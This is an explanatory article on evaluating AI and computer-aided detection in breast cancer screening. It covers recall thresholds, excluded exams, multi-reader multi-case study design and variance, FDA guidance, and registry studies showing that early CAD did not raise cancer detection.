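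Suppose an AI recalls every woman with a score of 60 or more. Out of 10,000 healthy women, 600 score at least 60, so the false alarm rate is 6%. Another 700 score between 50 and 59. The clinic then buys a new machine, and its images raise every score by ten points, for women with and without cancer. The order of the exams doesn't change, so the AUC doesn't either, but 1,300 healthy women now score at least 60 and the false alarm rate is 13%. Moving the threshold to 70 restores the original decisions.

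New machines probably caused part of the trouble in London. In the stored exams, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic model, compared with 6.3% for an older one. The newer model accounted for only 4% of the stored exams, so it hardly affected the average recall rate. Kelly and colleagues also pointed to changes in the mix of cases and in the readers, who had become more specific over the eight years between the exams used to set the thresholds and the live test.

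The researchers reset the thresholds using the recall rate because they did not yet know which women had cancer. They aimed for an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and a predicted arbitration rate less than 2.5 times the usual one. Service 1 met the first target exactly. At service 2, the AI's recall rate was still 5.3 percentage points above the first reader's.

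A clinic can measure its recall rate within days, but it can't tell from that rate how many cancers a higher threshold would miss. The whole silent run included only 73 cancers found by screening. If an AI catches 90% of 73 cancers, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about seven percentage points either way. Kelly and colleagues estimated that narrowing the margin to five points takes 150 to 200 such cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 exams, for each group of women that a service wants to check.

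### When a low recall rate is the warning sign

In London the recall rate made it obvious that the AI's scores were too high, but scores that are too low are harder to notice. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI on 22,673 stored Swiss exams from three makes of machine. They chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all machines together and then for each machine.

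| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams flagged, shared threshold | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| AI's sensitivity, shared threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Exams flagged, separate thresholds | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| AI's sensitivity, separate thresholds | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Sensitivity of double reading | 83.8% | 94.3% | 95.2% |

The AI missed about a third of the cancers on the Philips machine, even though the share of exams it flagged there, 5.0%, was the closest to the readers' recall rate. Judged by that share alone, the AI would have seemed to work best on this machine. A separate threshold helped, but the AI still found only 27 of the 35 cancers there, while double reading found 33. Changing a threshold cannot fix a poor ranking of exams, and Blum and colleagues suggested that some machines may be unsuitable for the AI.

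Even these figures overstate the AI's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same exams they used to measure accuracy. They also assumed that recall would have led to a diagnosis for every woman with cancer whom the AI flagged. Adding sensitivity to specificity gives a percentage point of each the same weight. In this sample, one point of sensitivity is about 1.3 cancers and one point of specificity is 225 healthy women, so one missed cancer counts as much as about 173 false alarms. This weighting helps explain why the AI flagged 12.7% of exams even with separate thresholds, while the Swiss programme recalled 3.1% of women.

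A software update can change the AI's decisions even if the machines stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a commercial program, Transpara, on the same 117,709 Norwegian exams. The AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928, while the share of exams with the top score of 10 rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

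| Share with the top score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening found | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Readers' false alarms | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The newer version agreed with the readers more often, both when they were right and when they were wrong. This makes it a clear improvement for a service that wants to replace a reader. If the AI had been allowed to clear every exam with a score of 7 or less, about 68% of the total with either version, the old version would have cleared 32 of the cancers that the readers found, and the new version 10. But the top score is no more useful than before for catching cancers that readers miss. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it.

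### Exams and women that the tests leave out

An accuracy figure covers only the exams in the analysis, and AI programs cannot read every mammogram. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had 242 exams that preceded an interval cancer. Their AI could read only 119, because the rest came from incompatible machines. Other studies left out fewer exams, but still a substantial share:

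| Test | Exams at the start | Left out | Reasons include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues, stored exams | 125,000 | 7.2% | implants, non-standard views, no follow-up |
| Kelly and colleagues, silent running | 10,878 | 14.8% | implants, missing or extra views, invalid files |
| Blum and colleagues | 28,016 | 19.1% | incompatible machine, images the AI could not process |
| Ambinder and colleagues | 27,298 | 10.5% | missing data |
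| Subelack and colleagues | 242 | 50.8% | incompatible machines |

A service that replaces readers with AI therefore has to keep some readers for the exams that the AI cannot process. In the British simulation, replacing one of two readers reduced the initial human readings by 46.4% rather than 50%, because two people still read the exams that the AI could not process. The excluded women may also differ from the rest. Kelly and colleagues noted that they required a later negative screen as proof that a woman was healthy, which may have excluded women whose circumstances kept them from attending regularly.

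Even among exams that the AI can read, its average performance may not hold for every group. Ambinder and colleagues compared women who had previously had breast surgery, or had a metal clip left in the breast after a biopsy, with women who had neither. The first two groups made up 21% of the 24,427 exams. The AI put about 6% of their cancer-free exams in its highest risk category, compared with 2.7% for the other women. About 5% of the women in these two groups who received the highest rating had cancer, compared with 13.6% of the others who received it. When the researchers also counted intermediate ratings as positive, the AI's sensitivity seemed about the same in every group, at 90% or slightly more. But the surgery group had only 21 cancers and the clip group had 20, so the true sensitivity could be as low as about 70% in either.

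The radiologists saw the AI's ratings, so this was not silent running. A high rating could have led them to look harder and find a cancer they would otherwise have missed, which would make the AI look more accurate.

Silent running avoids this influence but still has the selective labels problem. In the first weeks in London, the AI flagged at least 260 more women than the first reader recalled. After only three months of follow-up, nearly all of these extra flags count as false alarms, though some may have been right. The AUC of 0.98 has the same limitation. It shows that the AI ranked the cancers that readers found far above most other exams, but gives little evidence about how it ranked the cancers that everyone missed.

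### Pooled results, and who the AI is up against

Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of AI working alone, covering 1.2 million exams. The average AUC was 0.890, and the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, was 0.731 to 0.960. A hospital that knows only the average can therefore expect anything from mediocre to excellent performance. Accuracy did not improve with publication year between 2019 and 2025. This is consistent with the Norwegian finding that a newer version did better, because a gain of 0.02 on the same exams can easily be hidden by much larger differences between programmes.

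The researchers could also pool results from nine studies, which gave a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. These averages combine results at thresholds chosen in different ways. Three studies matched the AI's threshold to a reader's specificity, four used a cut-off from the vendor or the model itself, and two picked the threshold that worked best on the same exams they used for testing.

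How an AI compares with radiologists depends heavily on the radiologists. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, a Korean study, the AI had a specificity of 93.0%, similar to the 94.3% of Google's AI in Britain. But the Korean radiologists had a specificity of 77.6%, compared with 95.2% for the British first readers. In the Korean study, the AI would have recalled 7.1% of women, while the radiologists recalled 22.5%, with no significant difference in sensitivity. A British service that replaced its readers with an AI as specific as the one in the Korean study would recall more women than before.

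How the AI compares with radiologists also depends on the type of study. Allegretto, in *AI matches radiologist performance on mammo, DBT exams*, reported on a 2023 meta-analysis by Yoon and colleagues. In studies where radiologists read a set of test cases, their average AUC was 0.81 and the AI's was 0.87. In studies that took the radiologists' decisions from clinic records, the radiologists scored 0.96 and the AI 0.89, though this second difference could be due to chance. Most of the change between the two types of study was in the radiologists' score. Verification bias favours the radiologists in clinic records. In a reader study, the researchers already know which cases have cancer, but the radiologists read under test conditions and their decisions affect no patient.

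## Reader studies: many radiologists, the same cases, with and without AI

Researchers usually test whether an AI helps radiologists with a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, in which a group of readers interprets the same stored exams with and without the AI. Biopsy or follow-up has already established which women had cancer, so researchers can score every decision, including dismissals of the AI's flags.

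### How a reader study works

The researchers first collect the exams. In a screened population, 200 consecutive exams would contain only one or two cancers, so they add many more exams that show cancer. In most of the studies described below, between a quarter and a half of the exams show cancer. The researchers then recruit readers and train them on separate exams.

In the fully crossed layout, every reader interprets every exam both with and without the AI, so ten readers and 200 exams produce 4,000 readings. For each exam, the reader usually decides whether to recall the woman, then rates how suspicious the images look on a scale such as 0 to 100. The ratings give each reader one ROC curve without the AI and one with it. The uplift is the difference between the areas under the two curves (AUCs), averaged across readers. The FDA wants researchers to calculate sensitivity and specificity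 from the recall decisions, not from a cut-off they later apply to the ratings.

Readers may remember an exam they have already seen. In studies of concurrent reading, where the AI's output is on the screen from the start, researchers usually address this with a crossover. In the first session, a reader interprets half of the exams with the AI and half without. After a break, called the washout period, the reader interprets them all again with the conditions swapped. The FDA recommends a washout of at least four weeks. Because each session includes equal numbers of exams with and without the AI, both conditions benefit equally if readers are more alert in one session than in the other.

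Some software is meant for use only after the radiologist has finished an ordinary reading. Researchers can test it sequentially. The reader makes a decision, sees the AI's marks immediately afterwards, and then revises the decision or keeps it. This removes day-to-day variation in the reader, but the second look also gives the reader more time, which may help even if the marks are useless. Readers who know that help is coming may also be less careful the first time. The FDA suggests withholding the marks for a random share of exams and not telling the reader which exams these are until after the first decision.

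### Why readers and cases both count as samples

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a reader study of early CAD, had 19 radiologists interpret 120 exams, 31 of which preceded an interval cancer. They recalled the women with cancer in 190 of 589 readings without CAD and 248 of 589 with it, so sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%. The significance test overstated the strength of this evidence because it treated the 589 readings as unrelated observations. There were only 31 cancers, and one helpful CAD mark could change the decisions of up to 19 radiologists.

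A hospital wants to know whether the software will help its own radiologists with future patients, but the study included neither. The analysis must therefore treat the readers and the cases as random samples from larger populations. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz (1992) did this by recalculating each reader's AUC with one case left out at a time, to measure each case's contribution. They then separated the variation among readers from that among cases.

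Obuchowski and Rockette (1995) modelled the AUC directly. Chakraborty, in *Standalone CAD*, explains their model, which for reader j in condition i (with or without AI) is:

- AUC(i, j) = μ + τ(i) + R(j) + τR(i, j) + ε(i, j)

The terms mean the following:

- μ is the average AUC over all readers and both conditions.
- τ(i) is the effect of the condition, so the difference between its two values is the average uplift.
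- R(j) is how much better or worse reader j is than the average reader, with or without AI.
- τR(i, j) reflects how much more or less reader j benefits from the AI than the average reader does.
- ε(i, j) is the error due to having this particular set of cases.

The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases. If the set happens to contain many obvious cancers, every AUC goes up. The model describes this with four numbers. Var is the variance of a reader's AUC from one set of cases to another. Cov1 is the covariance between the same reader's errors with and without AI. Cov2 is the covariance between two readers in the same condition, and Cov3 is the covariance between two readers in different conditions. For J readers, the model gives:

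- Variance of the uplift = (2/J) × [σ²(τR) + Var − Cov1 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

R(j) has dropped out because each reader is compared with themselves. A larger set of cases reduces Var and the three covariances, but it does not reduce σ²(τR), the variance in how much the AI helps different readers. Only more readers can reduce that part of the uncertainty.

Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, splits the variance into a part due to readers, a part due to cases and a part due to particular readers finding particular cases hard. In a simplified version with J readers and N cases:

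- Variance of the uplift = A/J + B/N + C/(J × N)

Suppose A is 0.0016, B is 0.04 and C is 0.08. The margin of error in the last column is for a 95% confidence interval.

| Readers | Cases | Readings per condition | Variance due to readers | Total variance | Margin of error in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 0.00040 | 0.00070 | ±0.052 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.00040 | 0.00043 | ±0.041 |
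| 16 | 200 | 3,200 | 0.00010 | 0.00033 | ±0.035 |
| 16 | 400 | 6,400 | 0.00010 | 0.00021 | ±0.029 |

With four readers, using ten times as many cases reduces the margin only from 0.052 to 0.041, and an unlimited number would still leave it at 0.039. The study would measure precisely how much those four readers benefit, but the AI might help them more than it helps most radiologists. Sixteen readers and 400 cases give a smaller margin with fewer readings.

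Researchers can also save readings with a split-plot layout, in which they divide the readers and cases into groups and each group of readers interprets only its own cases. This works because having many readers interpret the same cancer adds less information than having them interpret different ones. Gallas compared this layout with a fully crossed one, in which every reader interprets every case, for a mammography study with 20 readers. The split-plot design, with four groups and 80 different cancers in total, gave a standard error of 0.023 for the AUC. The fully crossed design, with 30 cancers, gave 0.041, although it needed more than twice as many readings.

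### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

In its current guidance on clinical studies of CAD, issued in September 2022, the FDA regards a test under real clinical conditions as one option, but accepts that such a test may be impractically large when the disease is rare. Manufacturers may instead use a retrospective reader study with extra cancers or unusually hard cases.

Chen, Krainak and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Regulatory Science Perspective on Performance Assessment of Machine Learning Algorithms* that the FDA generally requires both a standalone test and a clinical test showing better diagnosis for a new device of this type. But the standalone test only has to characterize the software, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*, which also quotes a statement that the device is not intended to replace a qualified radiologist's review. FDA clearance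 of such a product is therefore not evidence that it can work alone.

In its guidance, the FDA warns about several biases in retrospective reader studies. Readers who all come from one clinic may not represent the people who will use the product. Using difficult cases can exaggerate the benefit if the software helps most with those. The FDA also advises against selecting extra cases according to how the software performed on them, since a set full of cancers the software is known to mark would favour it. Reusing a test set is also risky, because developers may gradually tune the software to it.

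The rules for bringing these products to market have changed little since then. By 2022, the FDA had placed software that combines detection and diagnosis in its middle risk class. As PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains, this lets makers of similar products use premarket notification, which requires showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In December 2025, the FDA invited comments on a petition to exempt several types of radiology software from premarket notification under certain conditions.

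The FDA rejected the petition on April 1, 2026. The petition had argued that radiologists readily notice changes in CAD that affect safety, Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA answered that in screening, a physician often cannot tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy. A radiologist overseeing the software may therefore not notice that it has become worse.

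A newer FDA proposal gives more weight to autonomy. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper under which oversight would be stricter for devices that act more autonomously and for those whose errors could cause more harm. The proposal covers generative AI and does not replace the guidance on CAD.

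### What uplift in a reader study can show

A well-run MRMC study estimates the average improvement with AI for readers and cases like those in the study, under the study's conditions. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* compared 7 breast radiologists with 13 radiologists in training on 100 image sets, 30 of them malignant. With CAD, the specialists' sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 84.3% and the trainees' from 75.4% to 78.0%. The improvements were similar, but the trainees with CAD still found fewer cancers than the specialists without it, so the average sensitivity of all 20 readers would not represent either group.

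Even an accurate estimate of uplift does not show how well the AI performs alone. In the study with 19 radiologists, CAD marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 cancer cases (51.6%), which is higher than the 42.1% sensitivity of the radiologists who saw its marks. But CAD also marked something in 73 of the 89 exams without cancer. A clinic that recalled every woman with a mark would recall 82% of healthy women, compared with 23.9% when radiologists decided. That recall rate made CAD unusable on its own, even though it raised the radiologists' sensitivity.

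Chakraborty argues that measuring CAD only by its effect on radiologists may have set too low a standard. If the software misses a cancer that the radiologist finds, or makes a false mark that the radiologist ignores, the error doesn't count against it. Developers who compare only aided with unaided readers therefore have little reason to fix these errors, but anyone who wants to use the software without a radiologist needs to know about them.

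An MRMC study can provide that information because its researchers know the true diagnosis for every exam, so they can count how often radiologists corrected the AI and how often they wrongly overruled it.

A study by Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) tested AI on 240 exams, both as support for radiologists and alone. *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a systematic review, reports that AI support raised the radiologists' AUC by 0.02, with a p-value of 0.002. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference.) The AI alone also scored 0.02 higher than the unaided radiologists, but with a p-value of 0.33. The p-values imply that the second difference, though the same size, was roughly three times as uncertain. We would expect this, since the first comes from comparing each radiologist with themselves and the second from comparing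 different radiologists with a machine.

Taken at face value, the two results suggest that the radiologists' oversight made almost no difference to the AI's AUC. But the uncertainty is large enough that they could have raised or lowered it by several hundredths.

### Enriched sets and the laboratory effect

Adding cancers to the test set can make a result look more favourable. With CAD, the 19 radiologists made 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false ones, or about two extra false recalls for each extra correct one. If the same changes in sensitivity and specificity applied to 10,000 screened women, 60 of them with cancer, the radiologists would find about 6 more cancers and recall about 694 more healthy women, or about 117 false recalls for each extra cancer. The cancers in the study were also unusually hard to see, so the ratio in a clinic could be quite different.

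This calculation assumes that readers behave the same way when cancer is rare. The FDA warns that they may not, because readers who realize that a set of cases contains many cancers may become more willing to recall patients, an effect it calls context bias.

Gallas describes VIPER, a study that tested how the share of exams with cancer affects readers, using digital and film mammograms without any AI. The images came from DMIST, a trial with 42,760 women. The share of exams with cancer was 11%, 29% or 50%, and each part of the study had 20 readers. The ROC curves were almost identical, but as cancer became more common, readers on average recalled more of the women with cancer and more of those without it. Specificity was highest in DMIST itself, where cancer was rarest.

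Readers in VIPER apparently told cancer from healthy tissue about equally well at each share of cancer cases, but needed less evidence to recall a woman when cancer was common. This supports using AUC in enriched studies, but it also means that sensitivity in those studies may be higher than the same readers would achieve in a clinic. Even the lowest share in VIPER, 11%, is about 18 times the share in the example of 10,000 screened women.

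VIPER cannot show whether an AI would help readers as much after the same change. A test could understate or overstate the benefit. If readers overlook more cancers when cancer is rare, a mark could help them more in the clinic than in a test. But nearly all marks in the clinic are false, so readers may learn to dismiss them and get less help.

VIPER was also not a good substitute for the DMIST trial, even though the AUCs agreed across these test sets. In DMIST, the AUC for women with dense breasts was 0.78 with digital mammograms and 0.68 with film. VIPER used images from women with dense breasts in the same trial, but found no significant difference between digital and film. The selection of cases, the different readers or chance could explain the discrepancy.

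Readers also know that a mistake in a study will not harm a patient. Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had interpreted in the clinic. On average, they had performed better in the clinic, where they had also differed less from one another.

If radiologists do worse in a study than in the clinic, an AI has more room to help them in the study, so the uplift may shrink in the clinic. This is one possible reason why early CAD did not improve accuracy in the clinic despite promising reader studies. The laboratory effect is an even more direct problem when a study compares radiologists with an AI alone. The AI gives essentially the same scores to the same images wherever it runs, so the artificial conditions worsen only the radiologists' results.

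### How to compare an AI with a panel of readers

Hupse and colleagues (2013) compared CAD with nine radiologists on 200 mammograms, 80 of which showed a malignant mass. According to Chakraborty, each radiologist and the software had to give a score and mark the most suspicious place. A cancer counted as found only if the location was right. The researchers then tested whether the radiologists' average differed from the software's result, which they treated as a fixed number. This test accounts for differences among radiologists, but not for the possibility that the software would have done better or worse on another 200 mammograms.

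Kooi and colleagues (2016) compared an AI with four radiologists on 398 small regions of mammograms, and wanted to account for variation among both readers and cases. The standard multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) software required data from each reader in two conditions, so they entered the radiologists as the first condition and four identical copies of the AI as the second. The difference between the AI and the radiologists was not significant (p = 0.253).

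Chakraborty found that this workaround gives the correct p-value but the wrong estimates of variance. It even implies that the radiologists do not differ from one another, so researchers should not use it to plan the size of a new study. In Chakraborty's view, the AI is neither a second condition nor an ordinary reader drawn from a population of readers. It is a special reader whose result varies only with the cases. The method therefore subtracts the AI's AUC from each radiologist's AUC on the same cases:

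- AUC of radiologist j − AUC of the AI = Δ + R(j) + ε(j)

Here Δ is the radiologists' average advantage, R(j) is how far radiologist j's advantage is from that average, and ε(j) is the error due to the choice of cases. Chakraborty applied this to a set of readings similar to the one that Hupse and colleagues used:

| Measure | CAD | Average radiologist | p-value, cases fixed | p-value, cases random |
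|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.817 | 0.849 | 0.012 | 0.32 |
| Cancers located, at a 5% false alarm rate | 45.0% | 49.3% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Cancers located, at a 20% false alarm rate | 59.2% | 71.0% | 0.00015 | 0.042 |

Once the analysis accounts for the choice of cases, the difference in AUC could easily be due to chance. About 90% of its variance comes from the cases, so adding radiologists would hardly help. In the invented example with four readers, by contrast, the problem was too few readers. The result also depends on how success is measured. The AUC, which ignores location, did not show a clear difference between CAD and the radiologists, but at a 20% false alarm rate all nine radiologists located more cancers than CAD did.

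Later comparisons used far more readers. *The top 100 most-cited articles on artificial intelligence in breast radiology* mentions a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which an AI performed about as well as 552 people on a British test for mammogram readers. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI with 1,258 readers on 1,200 mammograms, scoring cancers both by breast and by exact location. Chance differences among readers matter little in panels this large, but the choice of cases is still important.

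### Why beating the average reader is not enough

In the best-known comparison of this kind, also published by Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues in 2019, an AI did better than 61% of 101 radiologists. The AI had an AUC of 0.840, and the average radiologist had 0.814. A clinic whose radiologists are among the other 39% could still lose accuracy by replacing them with the AI.

The mix of cancers in the test can decide who wins. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* tested an AI on 249,402 Danish exams, which included 2,033 cancers. The researchers set one of its thresholds to match the first readers' average specificity. The last two rows of this table apply the sensitivities from the Danish exams to two invented test sets:

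| | AI | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancers that screening found | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Sensitivity for interval cancers | 21.0% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity for all cancers in the population | 62.6% | 63.5% |
| Test set with only cancers that screening found | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Test set in which half are interval cancers | 49.7% | 45.9% |

The AI is 6.5 points behind on one test set and almost four points ahead on the other, although neither its ability nor the readers' has changed. It moves ahead of the first reader once interval cancers make up more than about 32% of the set, compared with 27.4% in the Danish population. A researcher who adds interval cancers to make a test harder may therefore also make the AI look better than the average reader. The figures for each type of cancer are also biased, because the readers' decisions helped determine which cancers screening found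 and which became interval cancers.

Even if a fair comparison found equal total sensitivity, the AI and the reader would not be interchangeable. At this threshold, the AI flagged 78 more interval cancers than the first reader but 96 fewer of the cancers that screening found. Whether a Danish service would have missed those 96 without its first reader depends on how many the second reader would have caught and whether arbitration would have upheld the recalls, and comparing the AI with the average reader measures neither.

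## The first mammography software in clinics: promising readings, disappointing registries

American clinics adopted CAD based on tests with stored and selected exams. Elmore and Carney (2004), in *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*, pointed out that the FDA had relied on retrospective tests using sets of exams with added cancers, and that moving from such tests to everyday screening is difficult. In 2001, three years after the FDA's approval, radiologists still used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, according to Lehman and colleagues, radiologists used CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

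In *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, Yee (2011) quotes the statistician Donald Berry on why CAD became so popular. It came built into digital mammography machines. Medicare paid $16.50 per exam for it in 2008, and Yee reports that Congress had voted to require the payment. CAD's marks comforted readers, perhaps wrongly, and a radiologist facing a malpractice suit could point to them or to their absence. None of these reasons depends on whether CAD finds more cancers. By 2015, Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year.

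Researchers studied CAD in clinics in two ways. In some studies, the same radiologist judged each exam twice, before and after seeing the CAD marks. Other studies compared exams read with CAD to different exams read without it. Most studies of the first kind favoured CAD, and most of the second kind did not.

### Deciding twice about the same exam

The best-known study of the first kind is *Screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2001), in which Freer and Ulissey used sequential reading on real patients. Over 12 months at a breast centre in Plano, Texas, radiologists interpreted each of 12,860 exams without CAD, then immediately reconsidered the areas it had marked. They found 41 cancers before seeing the marks and eight more afterwards, an increase of 19.5%. All eight were at an early stage, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection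 of Breast Cancer by 20%*.

The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, so about 154 more women were recalled, or 19 for each extra cancer. Before they saw the marks, the radiologists had recalled about 20 women for each cancer they found. A recall prompted by CAD was therefore about as likely to reveal a cancer as one made without it.

The cancers fall into five groups, but the study could count only three of them:

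| | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Radiologist found it and CAD marked it | 32 |
| Radiologist found it and CAD did not mark it | 9 |
| Radiologist found it only after seeing CAD's mark | 8 |
| CAD marked it and the radiologist dismissed the mark | unknown |
| Neither noticed it | unknown |

Radiologists with CAD found all 49 known cancers, but this sensitivity of 100% is true by definition.

Suppose that the radiologists dismissed correct marks on ten further cancers, and that both they and the software missed another five. There would then be 64 cancers, and the radiologists' sensitivity would be 64% before they saw the marks and 77% afterwards, instead of 84% and 100%. The number of cancers found would still have risen by 19.5%, because the missed cancers lower both sensitivities in the same proportion. Researchers using sequential reading can therefore measure the relative gain in cancers found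 without waiting years for the missed ones to appear.

It cannot measure oversight value in the same way. Among the 49 known cancers, the radiologists found nine that CAD had not marked and dismissed none that it had. But they may also have dismissed correct marks on other cancers. *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography* (Pal, 2000) reported that CAD made 2.8 marks per exam, which comes to about 36,000 in all. Radiologists rejected 97.4% of them, or about 35,000, according to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. If those rejected marks included correct ones on ten other cancers, then CAD marked 50 cancers and the radiologists with CAD found 49, which would make the oversight value in sensitivity negative.

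The 19.5% is also uncertain because it rests on only eight extra cancers, so chance alone leaves room for a true increase of anywhere from about 8% to 38%. Pal reports that when Freer presented the results, the medical physicist Robert Nishikawa suggested that radiologists may have overlooked specks of calcium because they knew CAD was good at finding them. Any cancer they missed for this reason and then noticed because of CAD's mark would count as a success for CAD. But radiologists who know that researchers will compare their two decisions may also look unusually hard the first time, which would leave fewer cancers for CAD to add.

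Other sequential studies showed smaller gains. *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (Levman, 2013) cites an analysis by Nishikawa and Lorenzo Pesce in which detection improved by 5% to 20% across CAD systems.

*Computer-aided Detection in the United Kingdom National Breast Screening Programme* by Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson (2005) shows that readers can overrule a correct mark. Two people read each exam, so one could still find a cancer that the other missed. CAD correctly marked nine of the 12 cancers missed on single reading, or 75%, nearly the same as the 77% in Burhenne's stored-image test. But the readers overruled seven of the nine marks, so CAD led to the correction of only two misses.

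Twelve cancers are too few for a precise estimate. Still, Brem and colleagues had projected that 21.2% more cancers would be detected, assuming radiologists would act on every correct mark. If radiologists act on only two in nine correct marks, the projected gain falls to 4.7%.

### Comparing exams read with and without CAD

The second kind of study needs far more exams, because each group contains different women and only a few in every thousand have cancer. But it measures CAD as clinics use it, so its results include any effect of radiologists ignoring the marks or searching less carefully because the software is there.

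David Gur and colleagues (2004) studied 24 radiologists at an academic practice in Pittsburgh, who read 56,432 screening exams without CAD and 59,139 with it. The recall rate was 11.4% in both groups. The radiologists found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 exams without CAD and 3.55 with it, a rise of 1.7%. The confidence interval ran from an 11% fall to a 19% rise, so CAD could still have been useful, though a gain as large as the one in Texas looks unlikely. Gur limited his conclusion to his own practice, telling HealthDay that CAD had not helped detection "in our environment".

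Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) used registry data on 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three American states. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and their biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer had an exam with CAD, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that CAD caused 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer detected, about eight times as many recalls as in Texas. Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, reported that the paper sharply divided the field.

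The same group later analysed 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD and used it for 28 months on average. Yee reports that this time facilities found fewer cancers per 1,000 exams with CAD than before it, and that the false alarm rate typically rose from 8% to 9%.

Lehman and colleagues then compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 that radiologists had read with CAD and 129,807 that they had read without it. They adjusted for differences such as the women's age and the time since their last mammogram. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

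| | Cancers found per 1,000 exams, without CAD | With CAD | False alarm rate, without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gur and colleagues | 3.49 | 3.55 | about 11% | about 11% |
| Fenton and colleagues (2007), seven facilities before and after | 4.15 | 4.20 | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Fenton and colleagues (2011), facilities before and after | 3.6 | 3.2 | 8% | 9% |
| Lehman and colleagues | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.6% | 8.4% |

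Radiologists who use CAD may differ from those who don't, so Lehman and colleagues also examined the 107 who had read mammograms both with and without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that CAD made them worse at finding cancer.

The researchers were right to advise caution about this subgroup. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their exams, so the group had only 45,990 exams without it. If cancer was as common in those exams as in all the exams without CAD, about 226 of the women had cancer, and the difference in sensitivity would be about 14 missed cancers. Radiologists who worked both with and without CAD often did so at different sites, which may have had different patients. The confidence interval for the odds ratio of finding a cancer with CAD versus without it ran from 0.29 to 0.97,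 so the result was only just significant.

A 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies by Taylor and Potts, which Lehman and colleagues cite, found that CAD increased recalls without significantly improving cancer detection. Neither Lehman's larger study nor the earlier Pittsburgh study found an increase in recalls, so the extra false alarms depend on the clinic or the period. None of the comparisons found a clear gain in cancers detected.

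### Could these comparisons have hidden a real benefit?

Levman thought they could, because two separate groups of women do not have the same known cancers. Suppose a screening centre finds 800 cancers a year, and another 200 women are diagnosed with cancer within a year of a negative screen. Its measured sensitivity is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. If the centre then installs CAD and finds 100 cancers that it would otherwise have found at the next screen, its measured sensitivity becomes 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%.

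The increase looks trivial, although the centre found 12.5% more cancers. Before CAD, there were also 100 cancers that the software could have found, but they didn't cause symptoms within the year, so the researchers counted those women as healthy. Had they known about these cancers, they would have put the sensitivity without CAD at 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, and the improvement at nine points rather than two.

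Levman therefore recommended comparing the number of cancers found in the first year with CAD. In later years that measure fails as well, because cancers that the centre found early are no longer there to find. Continuing the same example:

| | Before CAD | First year with CAD | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening found | 800 | 900 | 800 |
| Cancers found within a year of a negative screen | 200 | 200 | 200 |
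| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 81.8% | 80% |

In later years, the centre finds 100 cancers a round early, but it has already found 100 of those that would otherwise have been waiting. The total is back to 800. CAD still brings forward the diagnosis of 100 women every year, and neither the detection rate nor the sensitivity reveals it.

This is a serious objection to treating an unchanged detection rate as proof that CAD does nothing, and it applies to Lehman's study too. To allow for a learning period, the researchers repeated their analysis without each radiologist's first year of using CAD and found no differences. But in Levman's example, the benefit would be visible only in that first year.

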